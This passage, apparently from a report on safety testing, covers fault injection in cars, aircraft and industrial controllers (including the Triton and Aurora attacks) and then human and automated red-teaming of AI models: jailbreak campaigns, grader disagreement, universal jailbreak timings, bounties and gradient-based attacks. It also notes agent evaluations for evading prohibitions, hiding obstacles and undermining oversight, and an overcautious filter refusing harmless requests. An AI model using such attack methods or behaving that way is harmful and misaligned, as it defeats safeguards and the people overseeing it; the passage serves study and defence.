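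Such checks cover only the situations that someone included. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over would usually have been the safe thing to do. Many searches end each run at the first collision, so they would have missed the mistake that followed.

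### The Boeing 737 MAX simulator tests

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, killing 346 people. Both had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the airflow. A high reading from just one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough to trigger MCAS. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

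NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing tested an unwanted activation of MCAS in a flight simulator during development. The engineers made the stabilizer, the horizontal surface on the tail, move as MCAS would have. The pilots could see a wheel turning beside them, feel the control column getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would recognize the problem and correct it promptly, so it rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating affected how strict the system's safety requirements were.

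Boeing injected the error, the unwanted movement of the stabilizer, but not the fault that might cause it. A faulty sensor also has other effects. On both accident flights, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and alerts showed that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The crews had to deal with these warnings while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Neither Boeing's simulator tests nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these extra warnings.

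Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to test how pilots responded to MCAS regardless of what activated it. One such test can cover many causes, but only if pilots would see and hear the same things in every case. A more realistic test would have added 20 degrees to the simulated sensor's reading and let the simulator produce the warnings, just as the accelerator pedal testers changed the signal instead of the motor's power. Pilots might still have coped, and the rating might have stayed the same, but Boeing would have tested the situation that crews later faced.

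The crews' reactions show how uncertain the assumption was. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault, the captain switched off the stabilizer's motor after several activations, briefly switched it back on, and landed safely. The next crew faced more than 20 activations in six minutes and didn't fully correct the last few.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA while the crash investigations were still under way. It wanted Boeing to reconsider every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, taking into account all the warnings they might receive, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It wanted other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners, and the FAA to alert foreign regulators. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots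 and to make those methods part of certification. The last two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots what to do first when several warnings sound at once, and then to require that such systems be installed.

### Rules for automated driving in 2026

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that their system drives at least as well as a competent human. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that their simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring the vehicles after release.

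The rules have no single pass mark. The law firm Sidley, writing about the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says they rely on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This makes it harder to tune a car to a published list of scenarios, a form of gaming much like the one Barr feared in bank stress tests. But the authority needs experts who can notice when an important scenario is missing. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

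Countries adopted the same requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such provision. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. January is more likely than the date WAM gives, about a month after the vote, because the 1958 treaty gives countries six months to object.

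The European Union supported the UN rules and has had its own since 2022, which originally covered only vehicles made in small numbers. Before a driverless model goes on sale there, an approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety evidence, checks whether its simulations are credible, and runs its own tests.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve a model before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Some states, including California, also require permits for driverless cars. Because the US voted for the UN rules, the government must start its own rulemaking process, but it can still decide not to adopt them.

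## Testing industrial controllers and their safety systems to failure

The system that shuts down a chemical plant in an emergency may go unused for years, so it can break without anyone noticing until it is needed. Manufacturers therefore inject faults into the system's controller before they sell it, and the plant's owner keeps testing the installed system for as long as the plant runs.

### Control and shutdown

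Suppose chemicals react under pressure in a steel vessel. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer, reads the pressure many times a second and adjusts a valve to keep it near 20 bar. If the PLC crashes or its valve sticks, the pressure could rise until the vessel bursts. A separate safety system is meant to prevent this by cutting off the supply of chemicals if the pressure reaches 30 bar. It has its own pressure sensor, controller and valve, so one fault is unlikely to disable both systems.

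The safety valve usually has a spring that closes it when the power goes off, so a broken wire shuts the plant down unnecessarily. Engineers call this a safe failure because it is expensive but harmless. In a dangerous failure, the valve stays open when it should close, for example because the controller's output switch has stuck in the "on" position.

### Fault-insertion tests

The controller checks itself for dangerous failures. It might cut the valve's power for a thousandth of a second, too briefly for the valve to move, and measure whether the voltage dropped. If the voltage didn't drop, the output switch is stuck on, and the controller cuts the power with a second switch.

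IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, requires manufacturers to show that such checks work. ISO 26262 adapts the standard for cars. Engineers first list how each component can fail, how often, and whether a check would detect the failure. They then insert faults into the hardware and software to confirm the list, especially where they can't work out on paper what a failure would do.

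The testers need a precise requirement as the test oracle. In an example from Control Design's *Reliable Safety PLC Software*, the controller must detect within one second any fault that shifts an input by more than 2 per cent of its range. For a sensor that measures from 0 to 50 bar, that is 1 bar. The testers might make 20 bar read as 18 and time the controller's response, as in the accelerator pedal test. They also corrupt the memory, stop the processor's clock and force the outputs on.

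The analysis and the tests together give the diagnostic coverage, which is fault coverage for dangerous failures only, weighted by how often each failure occurs. Testers can insert only some of the listed faults, so the figure still depends heavily on the engineers' analysis.

### Proof tests and failure on demand

Plant staff run a proof test, perhaps once a year, to find the faults that the self-checks miss. They make the safety system respond as it would in an emergency, check whether the valve closes, and repair anything that doesn't work.

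Suppose a controller develops undetected dangerous faults at a rate λ<sub>DU</sub> of 0.000001 an hour, or one per million hours. At t hours after a proof test, the probability that it has such a fault is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>, which is very close to λt when λt is small. The probability rises from zero just after one test to about 0.0088 just before the next, T = 8,760 hours later. The average is half of that:

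PFD<sub>avg</sub> ≈ λ<sub>DU</sub> × T/2 = 0.000001 × 8,760/2 ≈ 0.0044

PFD<sub>avg</sub> is the average probability of failure on demand, so this controller would fail in about one emergency in 230. If the pressure reaches 30 bar once every ten years, the controller will fail to stop it about once every 2,300 years. *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Lundteigen and Rausand) also describes the figure as the average fraction of the test interval for which the protection is missing, in this case about 38 hours a year. Most plants with this controller would have no gap during the year, but about one in 115 would develop a hidden fault and then run unprotected for six months on average.

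IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one before. SIL 1 allows a PFD<sub>avg</sub> from 0.01 up to 0.1, and SIL 2 from 0.001 up to 0.01, so 0.0044 falls in the SIL 2 range.

Better self-diagnosis can move the controller to a higher level. If the controller has 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour in total, the undetected rate used above corresponds to a diagnostic coverage of 90 per cent.

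| Diagnostic coverage | Undetected dangerous failures per hour | PFD<sub>avg</sub> with yearly proof tests | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.000004 | 0.0175 | SIL 1 |
| 90% | 0.000001 | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
| 99% | 0.0000001 | 0.00044 | SIL 3 |

At 99 per cent, the owner could in theory wait ten years between proof tests and the PFD<sub>avg</sub> would still be 0.0044. The calculation assumes that the controller reacts to every fault it detects, by shutting the plant down or raising an alarm that leads to a quick repair.

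The sensor and the valve can fail as well as the controller. *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, a paper from the control-system maker Yokogawa, explains that engineers therefore have to add up the PFD<sub>avg</sub> of all the components. If the sensor contributes 0.002 and the valve 0.005, a controller with 90 per cent coverage brings the total to 0.0114, which is only SIL 1. With 99 per cent coverage the total is 0.0074, or SIL 2, and most of it comes from the valve. A low enough PFD<sub>avg</sub> does not earn a SIL rating by itself, because IEC 61508 also has requirements for backup components and for avoiding design errors.

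The simple formula also assumes that a proof test finds every hidden fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this overly optimistic for many applications, because deliberately upsetting the process is often impractical or even dangerous. Staff at the example plant might send the controller a false signal rather than raise the real pressure to 30 bar. This would test the controller and the valve but would not reveal dirt blocking the pipe to the sensor.

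Yokogawa's formula allows for this. C is the share of hidden faults that the proof test can find, and L is the system's lifetime:

PFD<sub>avg</sub> = ½ × C × λ<sub>DU</sub> × T + ½ × (1 − C) × λ<sub>DU</sub> × L

If the original controller runs for 20 years and yearly tests find 90 per cent of its hidden faults, its PFD<sub>avg</sub> is 0.0039 + 0.0088 = 0.0127. This lowers it to SIL 1, and most of the risk now comes from the 10 per cent of faults that the tests can't find. Testing every month would only reduce the total to 0.0091. Improving the test, or replacing the controller halfway through the plant's life, would be more useful.

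### Security tests before start-up

These calculations treat failures as accidents. The estimate of one failure in 2,300 years holds only if the dangerous pressure and the hidden fault arise independently, but an attacker who controls both systems can cause them on the same day.

A separate series of standards, IEC 62443, deals with attacks. One part, IEC 62443-4-1, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2018), sets out how suppliers should develop secure products. Suppliers must test whether the security functions work and whether the defences stop the threats in the product's threat model. They must also look for vulnerabilities and carry out penetration tests, with testers who are sufficiently independent of the developers.

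According to CIP, a project that maintains Linux software for industrial equipment, the vulnerability tests include fuzzing, examining the places an attacker could reach, and searching the compiled code and its libraries for known flaws. The certification company Bureau Veritas ran these tests on CIP's software and found no critical vulnerabilities. This result is only weak evidence that a finished plant is secure, because an engineer may have connected a well-tested controller to the wrong network or left its password unchanged.

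The buyer therefore tests the assembled system too. Before shipping the controllers, the supplier connects them to simulated sensors and valves for a factory acceptance test, which the buyer watches. Nothing dangerous is attached, so the testers can cut the power, unplug cables and flood the network with traffic. After installation, a site acceptance test repeats the important checks with the real sensors and valves, ideally before any hazardous material arrives.

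Once the plant is running, even a harmless-looking probe can cause damage, because many older controllers can't handle unexpected network traffic. NIST, the US standards agency, gives examples in its guide to industrial security. During one ping sweep, a routine check of which machines on a network respond, a nine-foot robotic arm swung halfway round. Another froze a control system in a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. At a gas utility, consultants testing the office network strayed into the control system and stopped gas deliveries for four hours.

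Security testers therefore prefer a testbed, which is a small working plant built for experiments, or a real controller connected to a simulated plant. Each time the controller moves a valve, the simulator calculates how the pressure would respond and sends back matching sensor readings. Testers can then make the simulated vessel burst repeatedly without destroying a real one.

### The Aurora generator test

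In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory tested whether a cyberattack could destroy real machinery. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the test, known as Aurora. The researchers connected a 27-ton diesel generator to the laboratory's own power grid and sent commands to the generator's digital protective relay, a device that disconnects a generator when it detects a dangerous condition. Within minutes the generator shook violently, poured out smoke and stopped working.

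The relay had no broken parts and obeyed commands it was built to accept, so it could have passed a fault-insertion test. Engineers who design protective equipment usually ask what happens if it fails to act. Aurora showed that they also need to ask what happens if someone makes it act at the wrong time. Power companies were slow to respond, and in 2010 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, sent them recommendations on the problem.

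### Triton

Ten years after Aurora, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety system of a working petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) says they used it in June and August 2017. They got in through the plant's ordinary computers, moved to the industrial network, and installed Triton on safety controllers made by Schneider Electric, which gave them complete remote control of the safety system. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

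In August several of the controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut down safely. Investigators then found the malware and traced the anomaly to bugs in it. The self-checks had worked, but they caught a programming mistake rather than the attack itself, and a more careful programmer might have avoided it. Fault-insertion tests imitate parts that break at random, so they can't measure protection against such a programmer.

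Malware like Triton, which can disable a plant's safety system, becomes dangerous when combined with an attack on the process itself. Without that second attack, a process that is working correctly will keep doing so, according to an American analysis quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. A security team that tests only the PLC, or a safety team that tests only the shutdown controller, would miss the combined attack.

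The two groups also tend to interpret the same event differently. According to later press accounts, engineers investigated the June shutdown as an equipment fault and did not discover the intruders. After August, the attackers broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded.

Schneider Electric fixed the vulnerability in June 2018, though older controllers remained in use. The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks and locking the controllers in cabinets. The controllers have a physical key switch that must be in the "program" position before anyone can change their software, and Schneider said the plant had left it there. The FBI therefore advises showing operators an alarm whenever the switch is in that position. Staff can easily check both the switch and the alarm during a yearly proof test.

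### CISA's red team assessments

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends a red team to infrastructure operators that ask for one. Over about three months, the team tries to reach important systems without being noticed, then deliberately acts conspicuously to see whether the defenders react. CISA has published only a few of the results.

In the first assessment, a CISA red team tested a large organization with sites across the United States (CISA, 2023). The team sent tailored emails to seven employees and gained access to the computers of two of them. From there it spread to several sites. The defenders never noticed, even when the team tried to provoke a response. Multifactor authentication kept the team out of one important system, and the team ran out of time before it could try its plan for reaching another.

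CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, describes an organization where the red team got in through a back door that an outside tester had apparently left behind after an earlier security test. The organization's security staff had warned about the outdated software on that server, but management accepted the risk. After the earlier tester exploited the software, the organization installed a firewall but set it only to record attacks, and nobody checked whether it blocked them.

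Within about two weeks, the red team gained control of the accounts for the whole Windows network. It later reached a screen that operators use to monitor the industrial equipment, and could have altered data that managers rely on, but it found no route to the equipment itself. That last result is encouraging, but the team knew little about the equipment and was short of time.

The defenders found much of the team's activity after CISA reported the back door to them. To stop it completely, they would have had to switch off a server that hundreds of systems depended on. In one of the deliberately noisy tests, the team ran imitation ransomware on nine employees' computers, and only two of the employees reported it. Another test showed that someone had disabled an alert for new administrator accounts. The defenders turned it back on, and the alert worked when the team repeated the test.

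In August 2026 CISA published a comparison of two organizations whose defences it had tested by attacking them at the same time with nearly identical methods. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the government organization never responded because thousands of false alarms hid the real ones. The water utility isolated the first three compromised computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The utility's contacts then gave CISA's team access to another machine so that it could test the inner defences. From there the team reached a computer in the buffer zone next to the control network, but the defenders noticed and isolated that one too.

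WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes the utility's success to knowing what normal activity looked like and letting its defenders act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. The utility still had serious weaknesses. It stored some passwords in plain text, and the red team could get into every employee's cloud email.

These assessments test the route to the industrial controllers more than the controllers themselves, but some attackers can reach controllers directly from the internet. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* reports that five US agencies warned in August 2026 of AI-assisted attacks on Siemens controllers. The attackers use public scanning services to find controllers exposed to the internet. A small water company may have one person looking after everything from email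 to the treatment plant, and is unlikely to have time for a three-month red team exercise.

### What EU law requires

The European Union is moving some of the work to manufacturers, who can test a controller once for thousands of customers. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test it regularly and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, including those in products already on the market, with an early warning within 24 hours.

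The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 to machines such as robots and presses, and to safety components sold separately. Their control systems must not create a hazard when a part fails, and must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create one. A robot maker therefore has to consider both a broken sensor on the safety gate and an intruder who sends a false signal that the gate is closed.

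Neither law requires a red team exercise, and the Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers assess their own products for most industrial controllers. How hard manufacturers try to break their products will depend partly on the technical standards that support the two laws. One candidate is IEC 62443-4-1, and IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026) is a draft European amendment to it.

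## Human red teams against AI models

People who red-team an AI model mostly type messages and read the replies. Success is harder to judge than in a test of a bank's systems, where a red team that gains the power to approve payments has plainly succeeded, because people often disagree about whether a model's reply is harmful. Testers also have to decide what they want to learn, since one conversation can test a model's knowledge, its safeguards or its own conduct.

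### Capability, safeguards and unprovoked behaviour

Suppose a developer about to release a chat model needs to know whether it can write messages that would fool the victim of a romance scam, in which a fraudster pretends to love someone and then asks for money. Testers should use a version without safeguards, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. They also need to spend time on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do or would do.

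To find out whether the safeguards would stop a fraudster, testers need the version that the public will get, with every filter switched on. They also give the model ordinary tasks, such as selling subscriptions on a company's website, to see whether it deceives people when nobody asks it to. A model that writes excellent scam messages may be safe to release if its safeguards hold, but even safeguards that stop every fraudster may not keep the model from lying to customers.

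Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a December 2026 test that measured only capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated company network that it expected no model released that year to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. But it ran without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show that a member of the public could get the same help. Leaving out such safeguards is standard in cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

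Many campaigns test both what a model tends to do and what it is able to do. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models in 2025. They looked at tendencies such as flattering the user or helping with misuse, and at the ability to undermine human oversight. They had disabled some of the safeguards outside the models, so a harmful reply is evidence about the model itself, not about the product that customers use.

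Groups called "red teams" don't all investigate the same question. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes that team's job as finding the full extent of what models can do, while other red teams only attack safeguards. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading any safety evaluation like a laboratory experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support.

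### Planning and running a campaign

The developer in the example first writes down which behaviour is in scope and what would count as harm. A complete script for deceiving a widow would count, but a general account of how such scams work would not, because banks publish the same information to warn their customers.

The testers then record the exact version of the model and which safeguards are on. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so results for an earlier version may no longer hold. It also helps to test the safeguards one at a time. If the model writes the script and a filter blocks it, the product passes, but only the filter is protecting the public.

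Some testers get only an ordinary user's account. Others can see how each filter classified their messages, and the developer promises not to ban them. More access lets testers find weaknesses sooner, just as the source code helped the Michigan team. The developer also has to choose whom to hire and for how many hours. A fraud investigator would know which scripts work on victims, while a general tester might not.

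Red teams usually move from innocent questions to hostile ones. In Anthropic's tests of how models handle elections, experts start with questions that an ordinary user might ask, become gradually more adversarial, and try each prompt several times. The company's partners record the answers and compare them with its usage policy. Repetition matters because a model's replies vary. If an attack works one time in 50, a single attempt will probably fail, but 100 attempts have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

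In a longer conversation, the testers can adapt. They might begin by asking for dating advice, see which details the model adds, and build the next message on those.

After the attacks, the testers or separate graders decide which replies were harmful and how serious they were. A useful report gives the successful attacks, the hours spent, the number of attempts and the grading rule, although a published version should leave out the working prompts. After the developer changes the safeguards, the testers repeat the attacks with variations, because a fix may block only the exact wording they used before.

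### The campaigns of 2022 and 2023

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large campaign at Anthropic, in which 324 people in the United States, recruited through online job platforms, were asked to make an AI assistant behave badly. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. They made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, each with one of four levels of protection, and did not know which model they had been given.

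After each message from the worker, the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per turn to get a harmful reply and gave Anthropic data for training safer models. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

One simple protection was to show the model 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This made almost no difference against people trying to cause trouble, although an earlier test with fixed prompts had suggested that it worked well. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. The protection that generally worked best had the model write 16 replies and show only the two that a second model scored as least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that it worked well partly because its replies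 were evasive.

The campaign also had gaps that came from who did the testing. About 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. Since the workers earned more by finishing faster, some reused one template, changing a word each time. Nobody tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the models could write Python. Anthropic's own staff found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked, yet the published data contains no such attacks. When a model gave instructions for making a bomb, neither the workers nor the researchers could be sure whether the instructions would work.

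In August 2023, the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas let the public attack chatbots from eight developers. About 2,200 people each had 50 minutes at a laptop and did not know whose model they were using. They chose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to make false claims or reveal a hidden credit card number, and held more than 17,000 conversations. Judges accepted about 15 per cent of these as successes. The event involved far more kinds of people than a company could hire, but 50 minutes is enough only for fairly simple attacks.

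Since then, developers have brought in specialists to test for the most serious harms, such as biological weapons, and government institutes test some models before release. Models trained to attack other models now do much of the repetitive searching for failures.

### Graders who disagree

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rate each attack again. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

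κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

The statistic κ measures how far graders agree. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. For the attackers and reviewers together, κ was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure. If half of all attacks succeed, two graders would agree half the time by chance, so a κ of 0.49 means they agree on whether an attack succeeded about 75 per cent of the time.

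Researchers now often use software to judge whether an attack succeeded. The software applies its rule consistently, but the rule may be wrong. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated graders on the same replies from two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One researcher also labelled 1,040 of these replies by hand, half from each model.

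| Grader | Successful attacks on Llama 2 | Successful attacks on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A researcher using only the HarmBench classifier might conclude that Llama 3 was the safer model, but one using only OpenAI's moderation tool would conclude the opposite. The classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews. The moderation tool marked replies as harmful because they mentioned bombs, even when the model was refusing to help build one. After accounting for the number of comparisons, the difference between the models under the classifier could be due to chance, but the difference under the moderation tool probably isn't. The human labels can't be treated as the truth either, because they are one person's judgement.

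Small choices in grading also affect the measured attack success rate. With one grader that scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent if a score of 3 counted as a success and 1.3 per cent if only a 5 did. Wan and colleagues recommend stating what counts as harm, checking the automated grader against a sample labelled by people, and using a second grader when comparing models. Anthropic also advises testers to consider grading with a different model from the one they are testing and to read some of the transcripts themselves.

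### How long a universal jailbreak takes

AISI avoids some of these problems by measuring the attacker's effort. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak, which AISI defines as a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Getting a single toxic reply doesn't qualify, because someone trying to make a weapon would need a method that keeps working through dozens of questions.

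The time AISI's team took to break a model's safeguards against biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the team, gives about 10 minutes for the older model and over seven hours for the newer one. Davies called the measure rough, and the two times measure different work, because the team used an already public attack on the older model but had to develop a new one for the newer model. The comparison still shows progress, since the older model had no defence against an attack that anyone could look up.

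Only the first attacker has to spend the seven hours, because anyone who obtains the finished jailbreak can use it within minutes until the developer blocks it.

The improvement was uneven. Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about half an hour to five hours. Davies attributes these differences to how much work each developer had put in, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute giving the same explanation. In a public jailbreaking competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Progress was much slower for open-weight models, which anyone can download and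 alter, because an attacker can train the refusals out of them.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. A later comparison suggests that developers still differed widely in how well their models resisted attack. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers could break the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not show that the safeguards of those two models are unbreakable.

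### Bounties for jailbreaks

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws, and AI developers now do the same for jailbreaks. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Entrants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions using a single technique. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

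That version of the filters also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic relaxed it and in February 2025 opened a public trial with eight questions. In about a week, 339 people had more than 300,000 conversations with the system. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The first result was therefore partly due to an overcautious filter and did not prove that the system was secure.

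A company that pays only for successful jailbreaks can attract hundreds of people with different ideas at little cost. But some may keep a valuable jailbreak to themselves or sell it elsewhere. An hour of a crowd member's work also isn't equivalent to an hour of a specialist's. AISI's team also tested the constitutional classifiers, and Davies says it found several attacks, which it reported and helped to fix.

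In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about biology and chemistry. Entrants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement keeps dangerous attacks private, but it also keeps outsiders from learning much about how hard entrants tried.

### What developers publish

Developers describe their tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, more than 400 outside testers spent over 9,000 hours on the work. In one exercise, specialists in fields such as defence and policing compared replies from GPT-5 and an older model without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5's safer about 65 per cent of the time. Such a comparison shows improvement more reliably than a success rate, because the same people apply the same standard to both models, but it doesn't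 show whether either model is safe enough.

The 2026 cards devote more space to how models behave as agents. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists what the GPT-6.2 cards cover, including whether an agent gets round an explicit prohibition, hides an obstacle from its user or takes destructive actions. OpenAI supplements these fixed tests of known problems with records of real use and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

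Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google DeepMind combines automated tests with manual red teaming by specialist teams, and that its documents for the Gemini models report content safety and advanced capabilities separately. Anthropic's routine tests before a release include clear violations of its policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Anthropic writes in *Building safeguards for Claude* that its own models grade the replies, with some human review. Kumari notes that much of the testing still happens inside the companies, which choose what to measure and publish.

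### Long conversations and refusal rates

A model can refuse a request the first time and grant it after a few more messages. In 2024 researchers led by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and model tests, had people attack protected models over several turns of conversation. The attackers succeeded with more than 70 per cent of the harmful requests, while automated single-prompt attacks against the same defences succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Part of this difference may come from using people rather than from the longer conversations, since the study changed both at once.

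Anthropic's research post *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) argues that developers should test whole conversations. Kumari describes one of its examples, in which a user disguises a romance scam as a search for a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they show that the user is targeting vulnerable people. Anthropic fails the model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

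Counting a conversation as a failure if it contains any bad reply lowers scores considerably. A model that gives a bad reply 2 per cent of the time, independently at each turn, would score 98 per cent on single prompts but only about 82 per cent (0.98<sup>10</sup>) on ten-turn conversations. Real attackers would probably succeed more often than this calculation suggests, because they plan the early messages to make the later ones work.

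The post also objects to using refusal rates to measure safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score, but someone in danger needs sympathy and directions to human help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic counts it as a failure when a model merely turns away a user in crisis. In biology and computer security, the company wants models to help with legitimate work and withhold only the operational details that would enable harm. It therefore recommends counting both the harmless requests a model rejects and the harmful ones it grants.

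This makes grading harder. A program can recognize a refusal from a few stock phrases, but judging whether a reply would help a suicidal person requires a psychologist, or an automated grader that psychologists have checked. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index, launched on 1 December, that still scores models on refusals but also on whether they answer harmless requests and whether their refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

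Long conversations are expensive to test with people, so Anthropic has an AI model play the user and respond to the tested model. The conversation can then go differently each time, as it would with a human tester. In its guidance on grading, Anthropic warns that simulated users are useful but imperfect, and advises developers to compare their behavior with that of real users.

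## Automated attackers for testing AI models

An AI model that can play an ordinary user in a test can also play an attacker. Most automated red teaming follows the same loop, in which an attacking program proposes an input, the target model replies, a judge scores the reply, and the program uses the score to write a better input. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that human testers work this way too.

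A program that attacks a language model needs a judge to distinguish near misses from complete failures, so that it can choose which attempts to build on. A coverage-guided fuzzer also builds on earlier attempts, but it can determine with certainty whether an input reached new code.

### Test cases written by a language model

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) describes an early automated attacker. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a large DeepMind model. The researchers gave Gopher itself the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and it generated 500,000 questions. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, classified 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7 per cent) as offensive.

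Those questions were written without any feedback. The team then trained the question writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply from the chatbot, and the rate of offensive replies rose above 40 per cent. But the higher rate mostly reflected one weakness. The chatbot often replied offensively when asked what it would do if it were invisible, so training led the question writer to use the word "invisible" in 78 per cent of its questions.

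Even the simple version, in which Gopher wrote questions without feedback, found failures that people missed. Of its questions, 2.3 per cent were themselves offensive, compared with 36 per cent in a comparison set written by paid human attackers, so the automated questions showed more of what could go wrong when the user was polite. With other instructions, the method also revealed that the chatbot gave out real phone numbers as its own.

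### Gradients, search and reinforcement learning

Testers who can see inside the target model can calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful reply more likely. The result is called a gradient. A well-known method, greedy coordinate gradient, adds a short string of tokens (words or parts of words) to a forbidden request. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries them and keeps the best. According to Nasr and colleagues, one run takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to improve a string of only 20 tokens.

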